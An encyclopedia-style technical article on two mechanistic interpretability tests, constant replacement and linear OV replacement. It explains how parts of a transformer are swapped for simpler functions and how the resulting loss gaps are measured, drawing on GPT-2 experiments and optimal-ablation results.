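# Constant Replacement and Linear OV Replacement: Testing Whether a Simpler Function Can Stand In for Part of a Transformer Circuit

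## Attention heads, MLPs and what it means to replace one

Constant replacement and linear OV replacement are two tests used in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out which computations it performs. Both apply to transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. In each test, an experimenter replaces the output of one part of the model with something much simpler and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Constant replacement uses a single vector that is the same for every input. Linear OV replacement applies only to attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. It keeps the head's value and output weights (the "V" and the "O") but removes the computation that selects which words the information comes from in each prompt.

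"Constant replacement" and "linear OV replacement" are not standard names. Researchers more often say "ablation" or "patching", and the terms overlap in use. Mechanistic Validity's *Instruments*, a page of an online framework for judging claims about neural networks, surveys 58 tests and mentions neither name. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses "replacement" both for setting an output to zero and for overwriting it with one from elsewhere. The two names are best read as descriptions of what the experimenter does.

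### The residual stream

A transformer language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model keeps a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for the token there. In each layer, several attention heads first add information from the current and earlier positions to this vector. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream to logits. A component is one attention head or one MLP layer.

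*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the view of the architecture that both tests rely on. In this view, the residual stream does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the starting vector and every earlier component's output, and components affect one another only through what they add to it. Attention heads also add their outputs separately, but standard descriptions obscure this by stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum of one vector per head. Each head therefore contributes its vector independently of the other heads in its layer, so an experimenter can subtract that vector and add a different one.

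### Where a head looks and what it moves

Let x_j be the residual stream at position j, written as a row vector, and n(x_j) the same vector after layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before every component. The output of a head at position i is

o_i = Σ_j A_ij n(x_j) W_V W_O

where the sum runs over positions j up to and including i. The matrix W_V compresses the normalised stream at each position into a short value vector. The attention pattern A then mixes these value vectors, using non-negative weights A_ij that sum to 1 over j, and W_O expands the mixture back to full width. Since A acts across positions while the two matrices act within each position, one can multiply the matrices together first. Their product W_OV = W_V W_O is the OV map. (Elhage and colleagues write it as W_O W_V, because they treat vectors as columns.) Their toy models typically had 12 heads of width 64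 and hence a stream of 768 dimensions, which makes W_OV a 768 by 768 matrix of rank at most 64: whatever the head moves has to fit through 64 dimensions.

The pattern comes from two further matrices. The head forms a query n(x_i) W_Q at the receiving position and a key n(x_j) W_K at each source position, takes their dot products and applies a softmax over j:

A_ij = softmax_j [ n(x_i) W_Q (n(x_j) W_K)ᵀ / √d ]

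with d the length of the query vector. So the query-key part settles where the head looks, and the OV map settles what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues made this split the basis of their analysis, though they say that most of the underlying mathematics was already in earlier work. Mechanistic Validity's *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition* treats the two halves as separate questions and holds that a complete account of a head must answer both. Its own method inspects the weight matrices and swaps nothing in a running model.

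The input affects a head's output by two routes, through the attention pattern and through the vectors that the pattern weights. The second route is linear. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with the heads forced to use the recorded patterns. In a model with only attention layers, ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. But the recorded patterns came from the same prompt, so the second run reproduces the first exactly and cannot be used to test whether the head needed a different pattern for each prompt. Linear OV replacement therefore has to take its pattern from somewhere other than the prompt under test.

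A fixed attention pattern describes some heads better than others. In a two-layer model from the same work, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token, whatever that token is. A fixed pattern would describe this head fairly well. In the second layer they found induction heads, which search the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, such a head helps to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Its OV map may be a simple copying operation, but no single fixed pattern can describe its attention, because the position it copies from depends on where the earlier occurrence is.

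Because of layer normalisation, a head with a fixed attention pattern is linear in n(x_j) but only approximately linear in x_j. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. As Elhage and colleagues point out, everything except the division is a fixed affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector), which one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The division uses one scalar per position, which varies with the input. A substitute vector of unusual length also changes the scale of the stream, so normalisation changes how strongly later components receive everything else.

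An MLP has no attention pattern that could be fixed to make it linear. It multiplies the normalised residual stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as GeLU to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix. GeLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the two matrices cannot be combined into one. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues could not extend their linear treatment to MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Any linear replacement for an MLP has to be built another way, such as by fitting it to data.

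### Circuits and the claims people make about them

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out some behaviour of the model. The best-known example concerns sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The LessWrong post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* describes this circuit as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in the language model GPT-2 Small that together perform this task. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, the mechanism detects the duplicated name, suppresses it and copies the remaining name to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically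 test whether such a set is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest possible.

The claims under test have the form "component C computes function f in behaviour B". Mechanistic Validity uses nearly the same wording but names the model instead of the behaviour. For the circuit above, C might be one of the final heads, f copying an attended name to the output, and B completing these two-name sentences. A claim like this is true only if C matters to B and f is what C contributes. Evidence for the first condition is much easier to get. Mechanistic Validity's *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism* makes a related distinction between showing that components are causally relevant and showing that they have a particular organisation that produces the behaviour. It argues that standard patching experiments show only causal relevance.

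Replacement tests the second assertion directly. If C's contribution is f, then f should be able to stand in for C. The two tests start with the simplest candidates for f, a constant and a fixed linear transfer. Neither will confirm an elaborate explanation of name copying, but they can show that the explanation is more elaborate than the behaviour requires, or that it must include something a constant or a fixed linear transfer leaves out.

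### Replacement as an intervention

Replacing a component is an intervention in the causal-modelling sense. In a structural causal model, each variable has an equation that computes it from other variables. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* treats each component's activation at each position as such a variable. An intervention removes the variable's equation and sets its value directly, which cuts it off from its usual causes. To replace a component, the experimenter runs the model up to that component, discards its output, adds the substitute's output to the residual stream, and runs the remaining layers with their weights unchanged.

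Under constant replacement, a component's output no longer depends on its inputs. Linear OV replacement removes only the equation for A, so earlier components can still influence the head's output through n(x_j), but not through the queries and keys. In both tests, later components respond to the altered residual stream, and the measured effect includes their response.

Deleting a component is the special case of constant replacement in which the constant is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that a zero activation has no special meaning to the model, and they regard the average output over a dataset as slightly more principled. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt and later layers have come to depend on it, deleting the head breaks the model. This makes the head's computation look important, even though a well-chosen constant could replace it. Deletion can also make a set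 of components look more sufficient for a prediction than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components that its method had picked out for a prediction and zeroed everything else, and the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases. When the other components were overwritten with resampled activations instead, it survived in 3 percent. The paper attributes the higher rate under zeroing to the removal of components that push against the predicted token.

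Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, replaces an activation with one from another prompt. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", for instance, one can overwrite an activation with the one the model had on "The Louvre is in" and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such an experiment traces only the difference between the two prompts. And because the component itself computed the patched-in vector, patching can locate information but doesn't show how simple a function would have produced it.

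*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) goes further by resuming training after giving selected heads fixed attention patterns, so that the value and output matrices and the other remaining parameters can adapt. If the model then does well, a network can learn to work with fixed patterns in those heads. But only a test that leaves the other weights unchanged can provide evidence about whether the original network already worked that way.

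The first question is whether the component's variation from prompt to prompt matters at all for this behaviour. If it does, the second is whether a fixed linear transfer of information is enough, or whether the head's source positions must depend on the prompt. The answers depend on the test distribution, the set of prompts on which the experimenter judges the replacement. For example, according to Elhage and colleagues, an induction head attends to the first token and does nothing when the current token has not appeared earlier. A constant should therefore be able to replace the head on text without repetition, but not on text full of repetition.

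### Measuring what a replacement costs

The most general measure is the loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, where lower is better. It reflects everything that affects that probability, including effects unrelated to the circuit claim. For a narrow behaviour, researchers often prefer the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which ignores any component that raises all names equally. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when metrics disagree, partly because each component adds to the residual stream and therefore, ignoring normalisation, to the logit difference. They caution that the difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, and advise checking each answer separately too.

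KL divergence compares the two models' whole output distributions. It is the sum over next tokens of p log(p/q), averaged over prompts, where p is the intact model's distribution and q is the distribution of the model with the replacement. It is zero only when the two distributions agree completely, so it is above zero even if the replacement changes the model's output in a way that improves its performance on the task. This is useful because some heads consistently make the right answer less likely, and removing them can raise the task score. The drawback, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, is that KL divergence also measures variation that nobody cares about.

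Two derived quantities make results comparable. The replacement gap is the loss of the model with the replacement minus the loss of the intact model. The share recovered sets that gap against the gap left by the best constant:

share recovered = 1 − (gap of the replacement) / (gap of the optimal constant)

The optimal constant, an idea from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), is the vector that gives the lowest expected loss when it replaces the component. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00, the optimal constant raises it to 2.50, and linear OV replacement raises it to 2.10. The increases are 0.50 and 0.10, so the share recovered is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. On these prompts, linear OV replacement keeps 80% of the benefit of the head's variation while using a fixed attention pattern.

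That figure depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument* lists a recovery fraction of the same form that uses the zeroed model as its floor. If zeroing the head in the example gave a loss of 4.00, linear OV replacement would score 0.95 on that scale, and the constant would score 0.75 even though it carries no information about the prompt. Measuring from the optimal constant excludes the recovery that a fixed offset can provide. The share can also be negative, because linear OV replacement uses the head's existing weights and can do worse than a constant chosen to minimise the loss. When the constant's own gap is close to zero, the share is a ratio of two tiny numbers, so it is better to report the gaps themselves.

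## Replacing a component with a constant

The result of a constant replacement depends heavily on which vector the experimenter chooses. In GPT-2 Small, replacing a single component with the most harmful of the usual constants does about seventeen times as much damage, on average, as replacing it with the least harmful. The candidates below are ordered by how much data they need, starting with the one that needs none.

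### Zero, the mean and the mean at each position

A component's output on prompt x is a(x), and L(x, a) is the loss on that prompt when the experimenter replaces that output with the vector a and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The simplest choice is a = 0, which requires no measurements. The next simplest is the mean of a(x) over the test distribution. Of all fixed vectors, the mean has the smallest average squared distance to the component's real outputs, but this does not guarantee a low loss. A head that writes a nonzero vector v on half the prompts and −v on the other half has a mean of zero, which it never produces. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the loss is the squared distance from the intact model's output and the rest of the model is linear in a, with coefficients independent of a(x).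 Transformers generally don't meet the linearity condition because their later layers are not linear.

A component writes a vector at every position, so "the mean" is ambiguous. The experimenter can average over all positions to get one vector, or average each position separately to get a list of vectors. If all prompts have the same length, the list is the same for every prompt, but it still preserves any dependence on position. For example, if the repeated name is always at the tenth position, the list can hold a special vector there that marks the name for later layers, even though nothing has detected a repetition. A single vector used at every position can't do this. Passing the test with a list therefore supports a weaker claim, that the component's output at a given position need not vary between prompts.

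When prompts differ in length, even that claim is in doubt, because the position of the last token, where the model makes its prediction, varies between prompts. Li and Janson point out that in the extreme case, where only the longest prompt in their dataset of two-name sentences reaches the final position, the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation. To avoid this, they pooled all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

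Using a separate mean for each prompt template can leak the answer. In "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the right answer is the second name. If the sentence opens with "John and Mary" instead, the right answer is the first. If an experimenter averages the two templates separately and gives each prompt the mean for its own template, the replacement depends on the prompt. It may then carry the position of the answer to later layers, and that one bit of information is enough to choose between the two names.

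Li and Janson call a replacement total if its value is statistically independent of the prompt, and partial otherwise. Replacing a component's output with zero or the pooled mean is total. Resampling, which inserts the component's output from another prompt drawn at random, is also total. Counterfactual replacement is activation patching from an edited copy of the prompt, such as one with different names. It is partial because the copy shares most of its words with the original.

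### The optimal constant

The remaining candidate is the optimal constant. In symbols:

a* = argmin_a E_x[ L(x, a) ]

Li and Janson arrive at the loss-minimizing constant by asking how well the model could have performed without the component. If two replacements both remove all of the component's information about the prompt and one gives a higher loss, the extra loss can't be due to the missing information. Only the lowest achievable loss measures how much that information helped the model.

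No value drawn independently of the prompt can beat a*. Let g(a) = E_x[L(x, a)] be the expected loss with the fixed vector a, and let A be a random replacement independent of x. Conditioning on A gives

E[ L(x, A) ] = E_A[ E_x[ L(x, A) | A ] ] = E_A[ g(A) ] ≥ g(a*)

The second equality holds because A is independent of the prompt. Knowing that A equals some vector a doesn't change the distribution of prompts, so the inner expectation is g(a). The inequality holds because g is never below g(a*), so its average isn't either. The result covers replacement with zero, the mean or a resampled value. It doesn't cover replacement with a template mean, because knowing the value of that mean narrows down the prompts. A template mean can therefore score better than the optimal constant.

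In a deep network, a* has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by stochastic gradient descent on the loss, with the model's weights frozen. For an attention head, they fit the constant before the output matrix W_O, in the head's own low-dimensional space, which restricts it to directions the head can write to. If gradient descent stops short of the optimum, the measured gap is larger than the optimal one. The only error imperfect fitting can cause is therefore to make a component fail the test when it should pass, provided that the experimenter measures the loss on enough prompts not used for fitting.

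### How an arbitrary value does extra harm

Li and Janson separate two effects of a replacement. Deletion is the loss of whatever information a(x) carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm caused by the information the substitute carries instead. The substitute can make later layers process x as if it were a different prompt, or it can conflict with what other components have written, which puts later layers in a state that never arose in training.

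A classifier with two inputs and two labels can show the difference between removing a component's information and spoofing it. The model relies on one component to tell the inputs apart, and when intact it gives probability 1 to the right label. If the component's information is removed and the model responds sensibly, it gives each label a probability of one half, and the KL divergence from the intact model is log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model gives probability 1 to the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. The component distinguished the same two inputs in both cases, so all the additional loss comes from spoofing.

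Every total replacement deletes all the information the component conveys, so if one has a larger gap than the optimal constant, the excess is due to spoofing. The optimal constant keeps spoofing low by using a value that later layers treat as uninformative, or one that is a compromise between many prompts. But such a value may not exist when a component normally conveys strong and exact information, because every vector it could write may indicate a particular input. Li and Janson acknowledge that even the optimal gap then includes some spoofing.

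### Optimal constants in GPT-2

Li and Janson replaced each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time, on the two-name task. They measured the replacement gap as the KL divergence from the intact model. They did not replace activations at the first position, because it holds a padding token and its activations are the same on every prompt. Each mean or optimal constant was a list with one vector per position, pooled at the end as described above.

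| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled output | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual output | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for two thirds of the gap under mean replacement. It accounted for more than nine tenths of the average gap across all components, since 0.0035 is less than a tenth of 0.0405. Most of the spoofing must therefore have occurred in the components with the largest gaps under mean replacement, which are the ones a researcher would have singled out as important.

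The last column shows how closely each method matches counterfactual replacement on which components matter most. Li and Janson consider counterfactual replacement the best of the earlier methods where suitable edited prompts exist, because it leaves most of the sentence unchanged and so creates few conflicts. Optimal constants matched it most closely. This is a useful check but not independent proof of accuracy, since they also argue that the counterfactual gap is inflated.

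They then looked for small circuits by replacing many edges at once. An edge is a connection from one component to another, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. Each edge outside the circuit carries a constant instead of the component's real output. They used one constant vector per component for all positions, a stricter condition than in the first experiment. With 1,000 edges kept on the two-name task, the best circuit under optimal constants had a gap 32% lower than the best under counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than the best under mean replacement, and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

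In the same experiment, circuits that researchers had worked out by hand came closer to matching circuits found by automated search when Li and Janson used optimal constants. They compared the two kinds on the two-name task and on a second task, where the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under the other methods, automated circuits with fewer edges had gaps 84–85% lower than the manual circuit on the first task and 70–84% lower on the second. Under optimal constants, the gaps of the best circuits of the same size were only 29% and 42% lower. Li and Janson conclude that the manual circuits contain the important parts and had looked poor because of spoofing. That is plausible, but fitted constants also help any circuit. They concede that optimising the constants may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think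 this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms, but they offer no experiment to support this.

Optimal constants can also replace the outputs of whole layers. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 48 layers, Li and Janson replaced the output of every attention layer after a chosen point with a fitted constant at the final token position, keeping the MLPs. When the chosen point was around layer 35 or later, the KL divergence from the intact model was below 0.01. The prediction at the final position therefore depended very little on any prompt-specific information that those later attention layers brought from earlier positions. The tuned lens, which replaces all the remaining layers with a single fitted linear map, did not reach 0.01 at any layer.

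Another experiment on GPT-2 XL used a constant to hide the subject of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Earlier work had added random noise to the subject's token vectors, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. Replacing those vectors with a fitted constant lowered it to 8.7%. The experimenters then restored the original outputs of a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the best window of five layers under noise recovered 20.2%. The constant also made it clearer which layers contributed little, since windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise.

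### A component that passes acts as a bias

If a constant can replace a component, the component can be removed and the constant stored in the network's biases, the fixed vectors that layers add regardless of input. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves this for a single hidden unit, which outputs one number. Suppose the next layer receives

u = b + Σ_k a_k w_k

where a_k is the output of unit k, w_k is the vector of its outgoing weights and b is the bias. Fixing unit j at the value c gives

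u = (b + c w_j) + Σ_{k≠j} a_k w_k

This is the same layer without unit j and with the bias b + c w_j. The two networks give the same output on every input, so folding the constant into the bias adds no error beyond that of the replacement.

The same argument applies to an attention head. Let z be the head's mixture of value vectors before multiplication by W_O. If a constant c replaces z at every position, the head's contribution is always cW_O. One can add that vector to the attention layer's output bias and delete all four of the head's weight matrices. For an MLP layer, the constant already has the width of the residual stream, so it can be added directly as a bias. In both cases the bias must be added before the next normalisation step, because that step divides by a quantity that varies with the input.

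A list of constants, one per position, does not fold in this way. Asiaee notes that it contributes a matrix with one row per position, and implementing it requires storing that matrix and fixing the input length. Averaging the list over positions gives a true bias, but the experimenter then has to repeat the test with the averaged vector, because averaging may raise the loss.

Some methods for compressing networks use similar constructions. Li and Janson describe pruning methods that multiply each block's output by a trainable scale and add a trainable offset. When training drives the scale to zero, only the offset remains, so training has in effect fitted a constant to replace the block. These methods were meant to shrink the network, so nobody used the resulting loss to measure what the block had contributed.

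### Estimating the cost in advance

Fitting a constant for every unit in a large network is expensive. Asiaee's theory of replacement risk estimates the cost from quantities measured in the intact model. Let a_s be a unit's output on example s, and let g_s and h_s be the first and second derivatives of the loss on that example with respect to the output. Replacing a_s by c changes it by c − a_s. Over n examples, a second-order Taylor expansion puts the rise in loss at approximately

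(1/n) Σ_s [ g_s (c − a_s) + ½ h_s (c − a_s)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best constant under this approximation, as long as the h_s have a positive sum:

c = ( Σ_s h_s a_s − Σ_s g_s ) / Σ_s h_s

The first term is a weighted mean that gives more weight to examples where the loss curves sharply. The second corrects for any overall slope. If every g_s is zero and every h_s has the same positive value α, the best constant is the ordinary mean and the estimated increase in loss is (α/2) Var(a). This is the reasoning behind variance-based pruning, which removes the units whose outputs vary least.

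Variance alone ignores how strongly later layers use a unit. Asiaee's alternative measures how far a replacement moves the logits. If the unit affects the logits only through the term a w, replacing a_s by c shifts them by (c − a_s) w, and the squared length of that shift is (c − a_s)² ‖w‖². Its average over the examples is lowest when c is the mean, where it equals

Var(a) · ‖w‖²

A unit scores low if its output hardly varies or if its outgoing weights are small. The formula is exact for the last hidden layer of a network whose logits are a linear function of that layer. In earlier layers, it measures the disturbance to the next layer's input instead. (Asiaee also proves a bound that connects logit distortion to how two models respond to interchange interventions.)

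Asiaee compared the two scores using a symmetry of networks with ReLU units, which output positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number s multiplies its output by s. Dividing its outgoing weights w by s cancels this change, so the network computes the same function. This rescaling multiplies the unit's variance by s² but leaves the score Var(a) · ‖w‖² unchanged, because it divides ‖w‖² by s².

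Asiaee rescaled the units in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and used each score to select which 128 of the 256 units to keep, once before and once after the rescaling. The overlap is the number of units in both selections divided by the number in at least one. For two random halves it is about one third, since they share about a quarter of all units and together cover about three quarters. The variance score gave an overlap of 0.346, no better than chance, while Var(a) · ‖w‖² gave 1.000. In a larger image classifier, ResNet-56, the figures were 0.374 and 1.000. The perfect score follows from the algebra, but the experiment also shows how badly variance can do, although ordinary training may not produce such extreme scale differences.

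Attention heads have a similar symmetry. Multiplying W_V by s and dividing W_O by s changes the size and variance of z but leaves the OV map, and so the head's output, unchanged. A ranking of heads by how much their output varies should therefore use the full-width output zW_O. The counterpart of Asiaee's score for a head is the average squared length of (z − z̄)W_O, where z̄ is the mean of z.

These estimates are good for choosing which components to test, but they don't replace the test. Asiaee removed between a quarter and three quarters of the hidden units in the last MLP of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with a baseline accuracy of 84.62%. Before any retraining, accuracy stayed between 83.2% and 84.6% when the units were chosen by Asiaee's logit score, by variance, or at random. It fell to between 71.6% and 76.1% with the method that takes both its scores and its constants from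 the derivative formula above. Removing random units did little harm, so the constants probably caused the drop. Asiaee traces a similar failure in the small image classifier to fitting each unit's constant separately, as if the other units would keep their real outputs. When many units change together, their effects interact, so constants that are harmless alone can do damage in combination.

### What a pass establishes

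If the optimal constant leaves a gap close to zero, Li and Janson treat this as support for the hypothesis that the component provides no relevant information for the task. More narrowly, the result shows that the loss barely depends on how the component's output varies between these prompts when the rest of the model is intact. The output may still vary a great deal, but in directions that later layers ignore here or that matter only on other kinds of text. Later components may also compensate for the missing variation, which researchers call self-repair.

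A component that passes may still be important. If zeroing it raises the loss, it supplies a bias the model needs. But a pass rules out any account of the circuit in which the component's role on these prompts is to detect or select something. If a head is supposed to find the repeated name but one fixed vector can replace its output, either the claim is wrong or the prompts never required the head to find anything. The second can easily happen when the dataset is built from a single template and the repeated name is always in the same position.

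When no single constant works, the component may still be doing something simple. Li and Janson suggest fitting a small set of constants and giving each prompt the one with the lowest loss. If two constants are enough, the component might be sorting prompts into two classes. This test is lenient because the experimenter selects the constant after seeing the loss, so the selection can pass information about the right answer to the model. A safer test would use a stated rule to predict the class from the prompt, then check that the loss stays low.

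### Heads that pass with zero

Zero is the strictest constant to test with, because the experimenter fits nothing. A head that passes with zero would also pass with the optimal constant on the same prompts, since the optimal constant's loss cannot be higher. A head can pass with the optimal constant and still fail with zero.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads a model can do without in this strict sense. They studied 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, they scored every head, zeroed the outputs of heads whose scores crossed a threshold, and recorded accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could zero 12.18% of a model's heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The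 share ranged from 5.76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.60% for a version of OLMo 2 trained on preference data.

Their comparison of scoring rules shows why attention patterns are a poor guide to whether a head is active. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whose value vector is often close to zero, so they write almost nothing. Earlier researchers had used this pattern to identify dormant heads, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only 4.61% of heads on average within the same accuracy limit when they selected heads this way. The best rule in 8 of the 14 models used the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer. A head can spread its attention over many tokens and still write almost nothing if those tokens' value vectors are all short. The rule measures output before W_O, so the rescaling of W_V and W_O described above would change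 its rankings. This doesn't undermine the 12.18% figure, which rests on the measured accuracy of the models with those heads zeroed.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to zero afresh on every forward pass, so a head could be zeroed on one question and left active on the next. This is not quite a constant replacement. The percentage describes how many heads are idle on a typical prompt, and the fixed set of heads that can be zeroed on every prompt could be much smaller. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, in which how zeroing a head affected the loss could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Such a head could be replaceable by a constant on encyclopedia articles but not on code.

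## Replacing an attention head with its linear value-output map

If no constant can replace a head, the model is using information about the prompt that the head's output carries. Linear OV replacement tests whether the head has to choose the source of that information afresh on each prompt. The experimenter puts a fixed pattern P in place of the attention pattern A:

õ_i = Σ_j P_ij n(x_j) W_OV

Like softmax weights, the weights P_ij are non-negative and sum to 1 over the positions j up to i, but they are the same for every prompt. Computing the head's output therefore no longer requires its query and key matrices.

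### Choosing the fixed pattern

An obvious choice is the head's average pattern, where P_ij is the mean of A_ij over a set of prompts. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used this pattern in the largest experiment described below. Averaging requires no labelled data, and the rows of P still sum to 1 because every prompt's rows do. If the prompts differ in length, the experimenter can average row i over the prompts that reach position i.

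The average attention pattern can be unlike any pattern the head produces on a real prompt. Suppose a head attends entirely to position 3 on half the prompts and entirely to position 7 on the other half. The average splits attention equally between the two positions, so on every prompt the replacement adds half of the right vector and half of a wrong one. Another fixed pattern may give a lower loss. The experimenter can search for it by gradient descent, using a softmax over free parameters to keep the weights nonnegative and summing to 1. Using the pattern from another, randomly chosen prompt can't beat the best fixed pattern on average, for the same reason that a resampled output can't beat the optimal constant.

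The experimenter can also write the attention pattern by hand to match a claim about the head. For a supposed previous-token head, all the weight goes on position i−1, so the replacement adds n(x_{i−1}) W_OV. (The first position has to attend to itself.) For a head that supposedly attends to the first token, the replacement adds n(x_1) W_OV at every position. In a left-to-right language model, the first position can't attend to later ones, so x_1 depends only on the first token. If every prompt starts with the same token, n(x_1) W_OV is a constant, so this version of the test can't do better than the optimal constant.

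A third option is to let each position attend only to itself, which gives n(x_i) W_OV. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) includes a short proof that a head restricted in this way computes exactly this map, because each row of attention weights sums to 1 and only one weight in it can be nonzero. This version moves no information between positions, so it is a poor stand-in for any head whose function is to do that. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) also replaces attention with a linear map that acts on each position separately, but fits the map to imitate the attention layer's output. Unlike the own-position version, which uses W_OV unchanged, the fitted map can learn to approximate the information that attention would have brought in, to the extent that it is predictable from the current position's vector.

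### A prompt's own pattern tests nothing

If P is the pattern that the head produced on the same prompt, then õ_i = o_i, so even an induction head gets a perfect score. Recorded patterns are still useful for tracing how features influence one another. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this in a diffusion model with an image stream and a text stream. It holds the attention probabilities of one run fixed in the first 16 blocks, together with the scale used in layer normalisation. Attention then becomes an affine function of the value vectors, and a stored correction makes its output match the original to floating-point precision on that input. The match makes the influences on that input easier to trace, but because it is built in, it is not evidence that a different input would produce the same pattern.

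*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) runs the intact model once to record all the attention weights, then removes the chosen heads in a second run while the other heads keep their recorded weights. Removing a head can then change what information later heads move, but not where they attend. The results were similar to those of ordinary removal. The same technique could help explain why a linear OV replacement fails. If the loss returns to normal when later heads use their recorded weights, the replacement raised the loss by changing where those heads attend.

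### When the replacement is linear

With a fixed P, only the division in layer normalisation keeps the head's output from being an affine function of the residual stream. Let M be the fixed matrix that subtracts the mean and applies the learned weights, σ_j the spread of x_j, and β the learned bias. Then

n(x_j) = x_j M / σ_j + β

Many models also add a bias b_V to each value vector. Including both biases gives

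õ_i = Σ_j (P_ij / σ_j) x_j M W_OV + (β W_V + b_V) W_O

The last term has no sum over j because the pattern weights sum to 1. It is the same vector at every position and on every prompt. The intact head's softmax weights also sum to 1, so it contains the same term, and these biases can't contribute to the replacement gap.

If the experimenter replaces σ_j with a fixed number for each position, the head becomes an affine function of the residual stream. The error this introduces depends on how much σ_j varies. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) reports that in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the length of the vector at a given position varies by about 20% in either direction, depending on the token. A fixed scale would therefore make some tokens' contributions noticeably too large and others too small. *DifFRACT* avoids this error by storing the scale for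 each input, but the resulting map is valid only for that input.

A test of whether a head needs to select positions should let the normalisation scale σ_j vary as usual, because rescaling a vector isn't selection. The claim that the head is a linear function of the residual stream is stronger and needs a second measurement with σ_j fixed. Any increase in the gap over the first measurement is due to normalisation. Even if the head passes, the rest of the model is still nonlinear.

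### Why a constant can do better

Linear OV replacement can do worse than a constant, even though it lets the output vary with the prompt, because the functions it can represent don't generally include constants. W_OV is fixed and the pattern weights must sum to 1, so the replacement always adds a mixture of transformed vectors. Unless those vectors are the same on every prompt, the mixture varies, even if the head's real output doesn't.

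A head that selects tokens by content can pass constant replacement and still fail linear OV replacement. For example, a head might always attend to the full stop in a prompt, wherever it is, and add the full stop's transformed vector u. If u is the same for every full stop, the head's output is always u, and a constant replaces it perfectly. Linear OV replacement uses a fixed attention pattern, so it picks up the full stop only when it is in the expected position, and otherwise adds the transformed vectors of unrelated words.

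The squared error shows what the replacement needs to get right. Let a be one coordinate of the head's real output and r the same coordinate of the replacement. The best constant has an error of Var(a). The replacement has an error of

E[(a − r)²] = (E[a] − E[r])² + Var(a) + Var(r) − 2 Cov(a, r)

The first term is the error from having the wrong average, which a free bias can remove. With that error removed, the replacement beats the constant only if Cov(a, r) is greater than Var(r)/2. A replacement that is positively correlated with a can therefore still do worse than the constant if it varies too much.

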